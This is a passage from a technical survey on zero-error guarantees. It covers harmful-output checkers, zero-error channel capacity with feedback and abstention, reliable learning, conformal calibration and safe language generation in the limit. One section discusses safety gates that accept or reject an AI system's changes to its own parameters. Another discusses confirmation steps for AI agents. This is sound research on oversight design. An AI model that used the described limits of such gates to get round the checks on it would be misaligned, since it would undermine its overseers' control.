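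This supports the defender's point about physical devices, but the point also applies to a checker that refuses everything, because a fault could make it pass a harmful output. If "zero" has to hold despite every possible fault, total refusal does not qualify either, so the argument no longer shows that it is the only safe option. If "zero" means zero within a model of the system, total refusal qualifies, but so does any other checker that never misses a harmful output in that model. The collapse argument works only if "zero" has the strict meaning when it excludes proofs and the looser meaning when it admits refusal.

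An absolute guarantee about a real system therefore holds only relative to a model. *Neuromorphic Twins for Networked Control and Decision-Making* observes that engineers ultimately evaluate technical systems through mathematical models, and argues that a thorough assessment must include the computing hardware. The total chance of a miss is at most the chance that the model fails plus the miss rate when it holds. If the model allows no misses, the bound for the real system is the chance that the model fails, which is above zero.

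This affects how strict a checker should be. Suppose the score checker runs on hardware that accidentally lets through one harmful output in a billion. Tightening the allowed miss rate from 10^-9 to 10^-12 reduces the total risk from about two in a billion to about one in a billion, but also reduces the share of harmless outputs passed from 50% to 15%. Improving the hardware would probably be more worthwhile than tightening the miss rate further.

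A guarantee of zero misses within a model is still useful, because as long as the model holds, an attacker who tries a billion times does no better than one who tries once. But when a model fails, it may fail for every copy of the system at once. For example, if a specification omits a type of harm, any attacker who finds the omission can exploit it every time.

### A theorem about systems that modify themselves

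In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) applied this kind of reasoning to AI systems that propose changes to their own parameters, the numbers that determine their behaviour. A gate accepts or rejects each change. If the gate is a classifier, its input is a short list of features computed from the new parameters. Scrivens assumes absolute continuity, meaning that any set of feature values that has probability zero for unsafe changes also has probability zero for safe ones. Under this assumption, the no-miss rule implies that a classifier that never accepts an unsafe change accepts safe changes with probability zero.

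Scrivens's main theorem, which is about long sequences of changes, requires the miss rate at step n to fall at least as fast as 1/n^p for some p above 1, so that the expected number of misses stays finite even if the system runs forever. It also assumes that the distributions of safe and unsafe features stay the same over time and do not differ too much from each other, as measured by Rényi divergence. Under these assumptions, the expected number of safe changes that the classifier accepts is also finite, so the system eventually stops improving. The theorem does not cover miss rates that fall more slowly but still have a finite sum, such as 1/(n ln² n).

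For a finite number of changes, Scrivens uses the formula from the score example. If the system proposes a million changes and the miss rates may sum to at most one, each change can have a miss rate of 10^-6. With the means one standard deviation apart, the classifier can then accept at most 87 in a million safe changes. Scrivens compares this with a proof-based gate that accepts half of the safe changes.

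Much of this difference comes from the small separation. With the means 6 apart, the classifier can accept 89% of safe changes by the same formula, more than the proof-based gate accepts. That share would fall to half only after about a billion changes under the same total allowance. In a companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), Scrivens reports separations of only 0.06 to 0.09 for three physical systems. At separations that small, a classifier does little better than guessing.

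The proof-based gate starts from a controller that stays at least a distance m from every obstacle in a fixed set of scenarios. If changing the parameters by a distance d moves the controller's path by at most L × d, then every change smaller than m/L is safe in those scenarios. The gate accepts exactly these changes. In a test on a controller with 240 parameters, all 200 sampled changes within this distance were safe, and the gate accepted about 29% of proposals.

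Scrivens also tried the method on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, where the gate accepted about 35%. "Safe" meant only that the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value. Scrivens estimated L from samples, multiplied it by five as a safety margin, and acknowledges that the zero miss rate holds only if this estimate is high enough.

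Scrivens concludes that safety gates should rely on verification instead of classification, but the two gates compared receive different information. The classifier receives only features, while the proof-based gate receives all the parameters and can calculate how far they have moved. No unsafe change lies within the distance m/L, so the assumption of absolute continuity is false for the full parameters. A classifier that received this distance as a feature could apply the same rule and would also never miss an unsafe change. The theorem is therefore better evidence for giving a gate more informative inputs than for replacing classification with verification.

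Scrivens lists several exceptions. The limits do not apply if the features separate safe from unsafe changes perfectly, or if designers restrict the system in advance to changes that are all safe. They may not apply if the parameters can take only discrete values, as in models that store numbers at low precision. For a short series of changes, a classifier may be useful enough despite the limits.

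### Where zero-error capacity matters

Whether a harmful situation could have produced an observation matters for every checker. The zero-error capacity C0 is less relevant, because it concerns a receiver who must never be wrong about any message, while a checker only has to avoid passing something harmful. Suppose harmless files carry a valid signature 90% of the time and harmful files never do. Both kinds can arrive without a signature, so they are confusable and C0 is 0. But a checker that accepts only signed files never lets a harmful one through, and it accepts 90% of the harmless ones.

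The confusability graph also leaves out information that a checker can use. A harmless situation joined by a line to a harmful one may still produce other observations that the checker can pass. The share of harmless situations with no line to a harmful one is therefore only a lower limit on usable capacity.

The graph's Shannon capacity Θ matters when a designer can choose the signals, as with commands to a machine. *Best-Arm Identification with Noisy Actuation* (Karakas, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that sends commands to a distant agent to find out which action brings the highest average reward. In one example there are five commands, numbered 0 to 4, and each may be received as the next one, with 4 wrapping round to 0. If the learner and agent use the two-symbol pentagon code, the agent always carries out the intended command. The learner then needs at most twice as many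 rounds as with a perfect link, however often single symbols are misread.

Without a code, the agent carries out whatever command it hears. If there are six commands and each is misheard as a neighbouring one half the time, the learner may never find the best action, because each command's expected reward is the average of two neighbouring actions' rewards. Adding 1 to the rewards of the even-numbered actions and subtracting 1 from the others can change which action is best, but it leaves all these averages unchanged.

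With six commands, the learner and the agent can also agree on a timetable that alternates between even and odd commands. Two even commands can't be confused with each other, nor can two odd ones, so each command needs only one symbol. The learner sometimes has to wait a turn, but this again at most doubles the total number of rounds.

A designer may need less than full zero-error communication. Suppose that only command 4 is dangerous, and that the agent must never carry it out unless the learner sent it. In the five-command ring, the agent can receive 4 only if the learner sent 3 or 4. If the designer removes 3 from the vocabulary, a received 4 always means the learner sent 4. This leaves four one-symbol commands, whereas a zero-error code of the same length allows only two. Some commands will still arrive wrongly, and the learner will have to send them again. A 4 may arrive as 0, for example,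 but no error on the link can trigger the dangerous action.

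## Refusing, asking again and a small error-free link

The zero-error capacity C0 applies to a receiver who must name one message after a fixed number of symbols and cannot reply to the sender. A receiver who can reply, offer a short list, decline to answer or wait for more symbols can recover much of the capacity lost to the zero-error requirement, and on many channels all of it, while the chance of error stays exactly zero.

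### Feedback narrows the possibilities

In his 1956 paper, Shannon also worked out the value of a perfect return link, through which the sender learns each received symbol before choosing the next. Give each input symbol i a weight P_i, with the weights adding up to 1. For each received symbol j, add the weights of all inputs that could have caused it. Then choose the weights so that the largest of these sums is as small as possible:

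P0 = min over weights of max over j of Σ P_i, summed over the inputs i that can cause j.

If at least one pair of inputs cannot be confused, the zero-error capacity with feedback, C0F, is log2(1/P0). If every pair can be confused, it is 0.

In the five-symbol ring, each received symbol has two possible causes, so equal weights of 1/5 make every sum 2/5. The five sums always add up to 2, so the largest is at least 2/5 and no other weights do better. C0F is therefore log2(5/2) = 1.322 bits, compared with 1.161 bits without feedback. If symbols slip half the time, C0F equals the ordinary capacity C. If they slip one time in a hundred, C is 2.241 bits but C0F is still 1.322, because the formula depends only on which symbols each sent symbol can be received as, not on how likely each one is.

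Suppose the sender has 1,000 possible messages. Both sides divide them into five groups of 200, and the sender transmits the number of the group containing the message. The received symbol leaves two candidate groups, or 400 messages, and the sender learns from the feedback which two. They keep dividing the remaining candidates in the same way, and the number falls to 160, 64, 26, 11, 5 and 2. The sender then distinguishes the last two with the symbols 0 and 2, which the receiver can never confuse. The whole process takes eight uses of the channel. Without feedback, a zero-error code of length eight can distinguish at most 625 messages.

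Feedback adds almost no delay here. The code has a fixed length, and Shannon showed that rounding and the final step add at most log2(4t²) uses for t input symbols, or about seven for the ring. But the return link has to be instant and error-free. The formula is far easier to apply than the definition of C0. It immediately gives log2(7/2) for the seven-symbol ring, whose C0 is unknown.

*Sibson α-Mutual Information and Its Variational Representations* (2024) expresses C0F in a form close to the formula for ordinary capacity, as the maximum of a version of mutual information that depends only on which inputs could have caused each output. Shannon's condition about pairs still matters. In a ring of three symbols where each symbol arrives unchanged or as the next one, every two symbols have a possible output in common. The formula alone would give log2(3/2), or 0.585 bits, but C0F is 0. The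 sender can still narrow a thousand messages down to two, but no pair of symbols is certain to separate those two by a fixed time.

### A short list instead of one answer

Shannon credited Peter Elias with first noticing that feedback can raise zero-error capacity. Elias also studied *list decoding*, in which the receiver gives L messages, one of which must be correct. According to Wullschleger, Elias showed that the zero-error capacity for lists of length L is above zero exactly when there are L+1 input symbols that cannot all produce the same output.

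The three-symbol ring passes this test for L = 2, because no received symbol can come from all three inputs. With feedback, the narrowing scheme gives a list of two messages at any rate below 0.585 bits per use, which is the channel's ordinary capacity if symbols slip half the time. If the sender also has a separate error-free link, one bit on that link is enough to identify the right message. A single reliable bit per block, however long the block, raises the zero-error rate from zero to almost the ordinary capacity. The five-symbol ring needs no separate link, because its symbols 0 and 2 can carry that bit without error.

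Lists do not help on a line that flips or erases digits. Every codeword can arrive as the same string, such as a row of blanks if the line erases digits. The receiver then cannot rule out any message, so only a list of all the messages is certain to contain the right one.

Wullschleger calls the smallest workable L the *ambiguity* of a channel and calculates it for networks. In a chain of links the ambiguities multiply, so two three-symbol rings in a row leave four candidates. If an attacker controls t of n parallel links, each with ambiguity A, the ambiguity of the whole is nA/(n−t), rounded down. With one link under attack, three perfect links still give a single certain answer, but two leave two candidates. Feedback makes communication faster but never lowers the ambiguity.

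### Declining to answer

A receiver who may abstain can do so whenever more than one message could have produced the received string. In *The Zero-Undetected-Error Capacity Approaches the Sperner Capacity*, Bunte, Lapidoth and Samorodnitsky (2013) study the *zero-undetected-error capacity*, written C0u, which is the highest rate at which such a receiver's probability of abstaining can be made as small as one likes.

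On the line that erases one digit in ten, C0u equals the ordinary capacity of 0.9 bits per use. Suppose we choose 2^800 codewords of 1,000 digits by tossing coins. If at most 150 digits are erased, the expected number of wrong codewords that match all the surviving digits is below 2^-50. The line erases more than 150 digits in fewer than one block in a million. The receiver therefore abstains about that rarely, never errs, and gets 0.8 bits per use.

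On the line that flips digits, C0u is 0. Any codeword could have produced any received string, so by the same reasoning as the no-miss rule, the receiver has to decline every time. In general, C0u is above zero exactly when some output is possible from one input and impossible from another.

Abstention works without a return link, and it doesn't lengthen the blocks that get through. Its price is the blocks that the receiver declines.

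The capacity that abstention restores can depend on the exact probabilities. On the rings of three and five symbols, C0u equals C if symbols slip half the time, but it can be lower if slips are rare. Bunte and colleagues proved that as the noise fades, C0u approaches the highest rate of codes in which noise cannot turn one codeword into another. On the three-symbol ring, one such code uses all words with equally many 0s and 1s and no 2s. A slip can turn a 0 into a 1 but never a 1 into a 0, so none of these words can become another. There are nearly 2^n such words of length n, which gives about 1 bit per use, the highest rate for codes of this kind. If symbols slip one time in a hundred, the bound from Bunte and colleagues limits C0u to 1.043 bits, so abstention alone falls at least 30% short of the ordinary capacity C, which is 1.504 bits.

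### Resending until the receiver is sure

Combining abstention with feedback removes this remaining loss. Asadi and Devroye (2017), in *The adaptive zero-error capacity for a class of channels with noisy feedback*, work out a scheme that the information theorist James Massey had outlined in slides. The sender transmits a block with an ordinary code, which the receiver occasionally decodes wrongly. The feedback shows the sender what arrived, so the sender can work out which message the receiver will decode. The sender then transmits a verdict, using one symbol for "right" and another for "wrong", and repeats the block if the decoding was wrong or the verdict did not get through.

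The symbol for "right" must be able to produce an output that the symbol for "wrong" cannot. In the three-symbol ring, the sender can use 0 for "right" and 1 for "wrong", because a 1 never arrives as a 0. If the receiver sees even one 0 in the verdict, the message is certainly correct. When symbols slip one time in a hundred, sending the verdict three times leaves only one in a million correct blocks unconfirmed. Adding three symbols to a block of 1,000 lowers the rate by 0.3%. Longer blocks make this reduction as small as one likes, so the zero-error rate can approach C, which is 1.504 bits here.

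The drawback is that delivery has no deadline, because no fixed number of attempts is always enough. If one block in a thousand goes wrong, a message takes 1.001 attempts on average, but one message in a million needs at least three.

The return link need not be perfect. If it also has an output that one input can produce and another cannot, the receiver can use the link to confirm delivery. In Asadi and Devroye's scheme, the receiver accepts only blocks with a single possible cause. Each block also carries an extra bit that changes with every new message, so the receiver never counts a repeated block as a new one. A lost confirmation then causes only an unnecessary repeat. The scheme reaches at least C0u without errors in either direction.

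None of this helps on the line that flips digits. Polyanskiy, Poor and Verdú (2011) proved in *Feedback in the non-asymptotic regime* that when every input can produce every output, the receiver cannot tell even two messages apart without error if the average waiting time is finite, even with perfect feedback and no fixed deadline.

### A stop signal that never fails

The same paper shows that a single error-free signal is enough to change this. Suppose the sender can end the transmission with a signal that the receiver cannot mistake or miss. In practice, the sender might cut off the carrier wave, or a more reliable part of the communication system might deliver the signal. Polyanskiy and colleagues proved that, with such a signal, zero-error rates can come arbitrarily close to C on every memoryless channel with finitely many symbols, including the line that flips digits.

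The sender transmits a long codeword for the message and uses the feedback to see what arrives. At first, noise may make a wrong message look more plausible to the receiver than the correct one. The sender stops as soon as the correct message is more plausible than every other, and the receiver then chooses it. To send one bit on a line that flips one digit in a hundred, the sender repeats the digit until correct copies outnumber wrong ones. This takes 1.02 uses of the line on average, though one bit in a hundred needs three or more.

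That is 0.98 bits per use, which is above the line's capacity of 0.919. The excess comes from the timing of the stop signal, which also carries information. This contribution grows only with the logarithm of the transmission's length. In a transmission that lasts 1,000 uses on average, the timing can add at most about 11 bits to the 919 that the line can carry. So a stop signal that carries roughly 1% of the traffic raises the zero-error rate from 0 to the ordinary capacity.

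The table gives the highest zero-error rates in bits per use. The rings slip half the time.

| Available to sender and receiver | Flips 1 in 100 | Erases 1 in 10 | Three-symbol ring | Five-symbol ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed length only (C0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.161 |
| Feedback, fixed length (C0F) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.322 |
| Abstention (C0u) | 0 | 0.9 | 0.585 | 1.322 |
| Feedback and resending | 0 | 0.9 | 0.585 | 1.322 |
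| Feedback and a perfect stop signal | 0.919 | 0.9 | 0.585 | 1.322 |
| Ordinary capacity (C) | 0.919 | 0.9 | 0.585 | 1.322 |

Variable-length codes shorten the average wait but do little for a receiver with a deadline, who must abstain or guess if time runs out. For a line that flips 11% of its digits, Polyanskiy and colleagues report that zero-error codes with a stop signal reach capacity at average lengths as short as 30. For lines that erase digits, however, they proved that the best such code carries only slightly more than an ordinary code without feedback if nearly all messages must arrive by a fixed time.

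For an AI agent that acts on instructions, the natural counterpart is a confirmation step. The agent reads back the action it is about to take and proceeds only if it receives a signed approval. If noise can delay or destroy an approval but never create one, misunderstandings can only cause delay. The analogy holds only if a person knows which action is right and compares it with what the agent read back. If the user approves everything without reading it, the stop signal is no longer error-free.

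### Learners that never guess

A learner can also abstain. In the late 1980s, Ronald Rivest and Robert Sloan proposed *reliable and probably useful learning*, in which a learner sees labelled examples and then classifies new cases. It may answer "I don't know", but every label it gives must be correct. To count as useful, it must, with high probability, abstain on only a small share of cases. According to Hopkins, Kane and Lovett (2020) in *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers*, researchers had mostly abandoned this model by the early 1990s, and Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener later revived it as *perfect selective classification*.

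The learner starts with a class of possible rules and assumes that the true rule is one of them. It discards every rule that contradicts an example, and it answers a new case only if all the remaining rules agree. If they disagree, any of them could be true, so any answer might be wrong. This resembles the receiver who names a message only when it is the sole possible cause, but the learner's task is easier because it can answer while many rules are still possible.

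The method works very well for a threshold on a line. Suppose each case is a number, and cases are harmful above some unknown value and harmless below it. The examples show that the threshold lies between the highest harmless example and the lowest harmful one, and the learner abstains only in that gap. After 999 examples, a new case brings the total to 1,000. The new case falls in the gap only if it is the highest harmless or lowest harmful case of the 1,000. Each of the 1,000 is equally likely to be the new one, so the chance that the learner abstains is at most 2 in 1,000.

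The learner therefore never errs and still answers at least 99.8% of cases on average. A learner that always answers, by placing the threshold in the middle of the gap, would be wrong about once in 2,000 cases if the numbers are evenly spread.

A learner that must never be wrong may have to abstain on every new case when it is learning rectangles in the plane. Suppose that cases are points in a square, and those inside an unknown upright rectangle are harmful. If the rectangle contains one millionth of the cases, there is a 99.9% chance that all 999 examples lie outside it. Any new point could then lie in some tiny rectangle that avoids every example, so the learner has to abstain every time. A learner that always answered "harmless" would be wrong once in a million cases. Collecting more examples doesn't help, because the true rectangle could be even smaller. The same argument applies to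 intervals on a line. According to Hopkins and colleagues, Jyrki Kivinen proved that reliable learning of rectangles needs an exponential number of examples even when the points are evenly spread.

Straight boundaries in many dimensions lie between these extremes. For points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, Hopkins and colleagues proved that the number of examples needed to reduce abstention to ε grows roughly as (1/ε)^((d+1)/2). In nine dimensions, cutting abstention to a tenth takes about 100,000 times as many examples, while an ordinary learner needs about ten times as many to cut its error rate to a tenth.

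Their remedy is to let the learner ask which of two cases lies further towards one side of the boundary. For instance, a doctor might say which of two patients looks healthier. With these comparisons, and under mild conditions on how the points are spread, reliable learning needs only slightly more examples than ordinary learning. As with the checkers that could ask for a pharmacist's licence, a more informative observation makes the guarantee practical.

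### The star number

Thresholds and rectangles differ in their *star number*. A central rule and a set of points form a star if, for each point, some other rule in the class disagrees with the central rule at that point and agrees with it at all the others. The star number is the number of points in the largest star, or infinity if there is no largest one. For thresholds it is 2, because moving the threshold can change a single label only at the nearest point on either side. For rectangles it is infinite, because the central rule can be a rectangle that contains none of the points, and each point can have a tiny rectangle of its own.

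Hanneke (2015) proves in *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* that, with probability at least 1−δ, the region where the rules remaining after m examples disagree has probability at most a constant times (s + log(1/δ))/m. The bound holds for every distribution of cases.

The average abstention rate has an even simpler bound, with a short proof. Suppose the learner gets m examples and one new case. One of these m+1 cases is *open* if the other m do not settle its label. For each open case, some rule agrees with the truth on the other m cases and disagrees on that one. The open cases therefore form a star around the true rule, so there are at most s of them. The new case is equally likely to be any of the m+1, so the probability that it is open and the learner abstains is at most s/(m+1).

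If the learner finds out the right label after each case, the expected number of abstentions over T cases is at most s(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T), which grows like s times the natural logarithm of T. For a threshold and a million cases, that is at most 29 abstentions on average, with no errors.

If the star number is infinite, no such bound holds for every distribution. We can take a star with far more than T points, make each point equally likely, and let the central rule be true. The learner must then abstain on every point it hasn't seen, so it abstains on nearly all of the T cases.

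### When the true rule is not in the class

The guarantee of no errors holds wherever the cases come from, but the coverage depends on their source. An adversary who chooses the cases can make the threshold learner abstain every time by picking cases in its gap, but cannot make it err.

The promise depends on the true rule being in the assumed class. Suppose that cases are harmful above a threshold and also in a narrow band well below it, which contains one case in 10,000. With 999 examples, there is a 90% chance that none falls in the band. Every threshold consistent with the examples then classifies the band as harmless, so the learner passes every case in it.

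Wrong labels can do the same damage. If someone mislabels the harmless example nearest the threshold as harmful, the gap moves down, and the learner confidently misclassifies the harmless cases just below the true threshold. *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries* (Hopkins, Kane and colleagues, 2020) therefore gives a weaker guarantee when labels are noisy. With high probability, training produces a classifier that makes no errors relative to the best rule. This is a vanishing-error guarantee about the training. If the training fails, the classifier may repeat the same mistake whenever the case recurs.

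### Accepting a few errors

Recent work allows the learner some errors and studies what it gains in return. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) draws ordinary cases from a fixed distribution but lets an adversary insert any number of others, with correct labels. The learner doesn't know which cases the adversary inserted. It may abstain on those without penalty, but wrong answers on any case count against it, as do abstentions on ordinary cases.

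For upright rectangles, there is a learner whose wrong answers and penalized abstentions over T cases together grow only slightly faster than √T. It doesn't need to know the distribution, and the bound holds however many cases the adversary inserts. Learners of this kind abstain where they are very uncertain, but answer where a mistake would be very informative. A reliable learner cannot do this, because it is not allowed any mistakes. In the example of the tiny rectangle, a learner allowed no errors must abstain on everything, but allowing a small number of errors makes the task learnable.

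*Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026) allows arbitrary labels instead of assuming that the true rule is in the class. The method encloses each candidate rule between a lower and an upper rule, and each such pair answers only where its two rules agree. For linear classifiers and some neural networks, the learner makes at most roughly T^(2/3) more errors over T cases than the best rule in the class, and the limit on its abstentions on ordinary cases is about the same. If some rule in the class is always right, both limits fall to about √T. As T grows, the excess errors and these abstentions become a vanishing share of all cases, but the bounds allow errors to continue indefinitely.

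Errors and penalized abstentions cannot both be reduced without limit. Montasser cites two other 2026 papers, one by Yu and Blanchard, which prove that for some very simple classes, any learner that does not know the distribution must make on the order of √T errors or √T penalized abstentions over T cases. For a million cases, √T is a thousand.

### What calibration data can guarantee

*Conformal prediction* assumes nothing about the true rule, only that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely. The user chooses an error level α, and the method gives a set of answers that contains the right one with probability at least 1−α. It uses a score for how badly an answer fits a case, and computes the right answer's score for each of n calibration cases. For a new case, it includes every answer whose score is no higher than the k-th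 lowest of these n scores, where k is (n+1)(1−α), rounded up.

With 999 calibration cases and an error level of 1%, k is 990. If α is below 1/(n+1), k becomes n+1. There is no (n+1)th score among the n, so the method has to include every possible answer.

This is a limit on what the data can support. If there are no ties, the new case's right answer has the highest of all n+1 scores with probability 1/(n+1), so even a cut-off at the highest calibration score fails with that probability. Adding a safety margin does not help without further assumptions, because the scores might be so widely spread that the highest nearly always exceeds the next highest by more than any margin calculated from the rest.

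A checker that relies on known harmful outputs has the same problem in reverse. Suppose it passes an output only if the output's harm score is lower than those of all n harmful examples. A new harmful output scores lower than all of them, and so passes, with probability 1/(n+1). To guarantee a miss rate of one in a billion, the checker needs 999,999,999 harmful examples, and with fewer it has to reject every output. No finite number of examples can guarantee a miss rate of zero.

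With 999 examples, a conformal checker cannot guarantee a miss rate below one in a thousand unless it blocks everything, while the threshold learner guarantees zero errors and answers 99.8% of cases. This stronger guarantee depends on the assumption that the true rule is a threshold, which the 999 examples cannot prove.

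## Text generators that must stay inside a permitted set

Unlike the threshold learner, which classifies cases it is given, a text generator chooses its own outputs, so it can keep to strings known to be permitted. But it gets no feedback on which of its outputs were wrong.

In *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), Kleinberg and Mullainathan modeled this task as a game. A *language* here is any infinite set of strings, such as all grammatical English sentences. Both players know a list of candidate languages L1, L2, L3 and so on. An adversary secretly picks one of them, K, and lists its strings one at a time, in any order, without omitting any. After each string, the generator outputs a string that the adversary hasn't listed yet. It *generates in the limit* if, from some point on, all its outputs belong to K. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that one algorithm can do this for every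 *countable* collection, meaning any that can be written as such a list. One example is the collection of infinite languages described by context-free grammars.

### Generating without identifying

The result was surprising because Mark Gold had proved in 1967 that a learner who has to name K can fail even on simple collections. Suppose the candidates are the set of all integers and, for each integer i, the set of integers from i upwards. The adversary lists 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner guesses "0 upwards", which it must eventually do because that set could be K. The adversary then lists −1 and continues upwards until the learner guesses "−1 upwards", then does the same from −2, and so on. If the learner fails to make one of these guesses, it never names the set being listed. If it makes them all, the adversary ends up listing every integer, so K is the set of all integers and the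 learner has named a wrong set infinitely often.

Generation is trivial for the same collection. Any number larger than those listed so far belongs to every candidate that fits them, so the generator never makes a mistake, although it may never identify K.

*On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) explains that, for collections in general, a generator can get stuck on the wrong candidate if it always uses the first one on the list that contains every string seen so far. If a candidate listed before K contains all of K plus other strings, no string from K will ever rule it out.

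Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm instead favors smaller languages. A candidate is *critical* if it contains every string listed so far and is a subset of every earlier candidate that also does. At step t, the generator outputs an unlisted string from the last critical language among the first t candidates. If K is candidate number z, only z−1 candidates come before it. Each of these that lacks some string of K drops out when the adversary lists that string. After some finite time, all the remaining earlier candidates contain K, so K is critical from then on. Any later critical language must be a subset of K, so every output is valid once K is also among the first t candidates.

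### How much of the language the generator covers

The algorithm avoids errors by moving to smaller and smaller sets, and may end up covering very little of K. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an English generator that repeats one short sentence of praise forever, adding another "very" each time. It never makes a mistake, but it has almost no *breadth*, the measure of a generator's usable capacity.

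In the strictest version, *exact breadth*, the generator can output a whole set at each step, and this set must eventually contain every unlisted string of K and nothing else. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) proved in *On Characterizations for Language Generation* that this is possible exactly when the learner could identify K. Dana Angluin worked out in 1980 which collections allow identification. Each language must have a finite subset, called a *tell-tale*, such that no candidate containing the tell-tale is a proper subset of the language. In the example above, the set of all integers has no tell-tale, because any finite set of integers also fits inside "i upwards" for some i.

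Allowing the generator to miss finitely many strings helps a little, but not enough for the regular languages, which are far simpler than human languages. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024) independently reached a similar result in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*.

These results require the generator to produce almost all of K, which makes validity look very demanding. Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei proposed a less strict measure in *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025). They rank all strings in a fixed order, for example by importance, and take the share of the first n strings of K that the generator outputs before the adversary lists them. The *lower density* is the lowest level to which this share keeps returning as n grows. It can be zero for the original algorithm. They first found an algorithm that guarantees a lower density of 1/8 for every countable collection,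 and then, in *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025), one that guarantees 1/2.

No deterministic generator can guarantee covering more than 1/2 of K, even if it knows K from the start. The adversary can nearly always list the highest-ranked string that neither side has used, so the two sides split the language between them. This limit comes from the rule against repeating listed strings, not from avoiding errors, so by this measure a generator can stop making errors without losing breadth.

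Cai and colleagues achieve a density of 1/2 with a simpler algorithm. The original algorithm loses density when the adversary lists a string outside the generator's current guess, which shows that the guess was too narrow. The new one considers further candidates only after keeping the same guess for a very long time, and this wait doubles at each stage. By the time a guess proves too narrow, the generator has already output many higher-ranked strings, so such losses affect only about log n of the first n strings. If the adversary must fix its order in advance, a generator that makes random choices can raise the density to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

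A generator with a density of 1/2 can still neglect whole topics, because good coverage elsewhere makes up for the gaps. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026) therefore places the strings on a line or a grid and requires coverage in every sufficiently large region. On a line, the best guarantee depends on the collection of candidate languages and can be anything from 0 to 1/2, but a single generator can achieve the best value for every candidate. In two or more dimensions this is not always possible, and better coverage of one language may mean worse coverage of another. Language models represent text as points in many dimensions, so the higher-dimensional case is probably more relevant to them.

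### Staying out of a harmful language

So far an output is wrong only if it falls outside K. *Safe Language Generation in the Limit* (Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos, 2026) adds a second unknown language H, which contains the harmful strings and may overlap with K. The adversary lists the strings of both languages and labels each one as belonging to K or to H. A string in both eventually appears under both labels, but it may look safe until it appears under the label H. The generator must eventually output only new strings that are in K and not in H. If there are only finitely many strings of K outside H, or none, it must eventually output a special refusal symbol every time.

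Naming the safe set can be impossible even when the learner is given the harmful examples. In one construction, K is the set of all integers, and H contains 0, the positive even numbers and possibly some negative numbers. The adversary first behaves as if no negative number were harmful. Once the learner names the safe set this implies, the adversary lists −1 as harmful, waits for the learner to name the new safe set, lists −2, and so on. If this never ends, every negative number is harmful and the safe set is the positive odd numbers, but the learner has named a wrong set infinitely often.

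Anastasopoulos and colleagues argue that safe generation is at least as hard as identification. They suppose that a safe generator works for all collections, and use it to compare two languages, A and B. If A is the true language and B is the harmful one, a safe string exists only if A is not contained in B, so the generator's behaviour eventually shows whether B contains A. To identify the true language, the learner uses these comparisons to sort the candidates that fit the listed strings, placing subsets before supersets, and names the first.

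The last step has a gap. For the sets of integers from i upwards, it is known from the start which sets contain which, yet identification is still impossible. If K is all the integers and the adversary introduces negative numbers slowly enough, some smaller set always fits the listed numbers and comes first. The proof assumes that all these wrong candidates are eventually ruled out, which is true of finitely many candidates but not of infinitely many. So the argument does not show that safe generation is as hard as identification for every collection.

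Still, no generator can be safe for every collection, and the refusal symbol makes this easy to prove. Let K be all the positive integers. Let H be either K itself or the even numbers plus the odd numbers up to some limit. If there is a limit, the generator must eventually output odd numbers above it. The adversary waits for one, lists more odd numbers as harmful, and waits again. If this goes on forever, H equals K, so a safe generator would have to refuse every time from some point on, but this one has output numbers infinitely often.

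Anastasopoulos and colleagues also define a relaxed version, in which any output is acceptable when there are too few safe strings. This makes the example easy, because the only difficulty was having to recognise that nothing safe was left. The generator can output a new odd number higher than any odd number on the harmful list so far, which is eventually safe if H has a limit and acceptable if it has none.

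Other cases stay impossible without the refusal symbol. Suppose K is either all the positive integers or the even numbers plus the first n odd numbers, for some n. H is either all the even numbers or the multiples of 4 plus the even numbers up to 2n. The adversary starts with n = 1 and lists the only odd number in K straight away. The new safe strings are now the even numbers above 2n that aren't multiples of 4, so a working generator must eventually output one. When it does, the adversary raises n by one and lists the next odd number. In the long run, K is all the positive integers and H is all the even numbers. Infinitely many odd numbers are safe, but the generator outputs harmful even numbers infinitely often.

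This second example depends on the generator having to produce new strings. A generator that may repeat itself can always output the earliest listed string of K that the adversary has not yet listed as harmful. If K contains a safe string, the generator changes its output only finitely many times and then repeats one safe string forever.

Anastasopoulos and colleagues identify some cases where safe generation is possible:

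- **Every candidate for K has infinitely many strings outside every candidate for H.** The generator picks a small candidate for K, as Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm does, and a large candidate for H. For H, the strategy that gets stuck is just what is needed, because the first candidate that fits the harmful examples eventually settles on a set that contains all of H. The generator never has to identify either language.
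- **Only finitely many strings of K are harmful.** A generator that never repeats itself can output each of these at most once, so it eventually leaves them all behind.
- **The generator can identify both languages and ask an oracle whether one contains the other.** For the refusal rule to work, the oracle would also have to recognise when the difference is finite.

They conclude that a very broad definition of harm can by itself make the task impossible, and that narrow definitions are more promising. The integer examples support this, since the adversary wins in them by letting the harmful set grow without limit.

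### Mistakes before the limit

A guarantee "in the limit" allows any finite number of harmful outputs before they stop, and the generator may never detect that they have stopped. This is much weaker than the guarantee of a zero-error code.

*No-Regret Language Generation* (Li, Raman and Tewari, 2026) shows how little such a guarantee can constrain outputs in any particular period. Suppose the candidates are all the languages that omit only finitely many strings. This collection is countable, so generation in the limit is possible. But for any generator and any number T, some candidate excludes all of the generator's first T outputs and still contains every string the adversary has listed. A generator could therefore output a million harmful strings in a row and still satisfy the definition.

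*Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold, 2026) gives an example with a collection of two languages that share n strings. The generator can safely output the shared strings first, but then it must guess which language is the permitted one. Its only mistake may come as late as step n+1, so the time of the last mistake is a poor measure of how many mistakes the generator makes.

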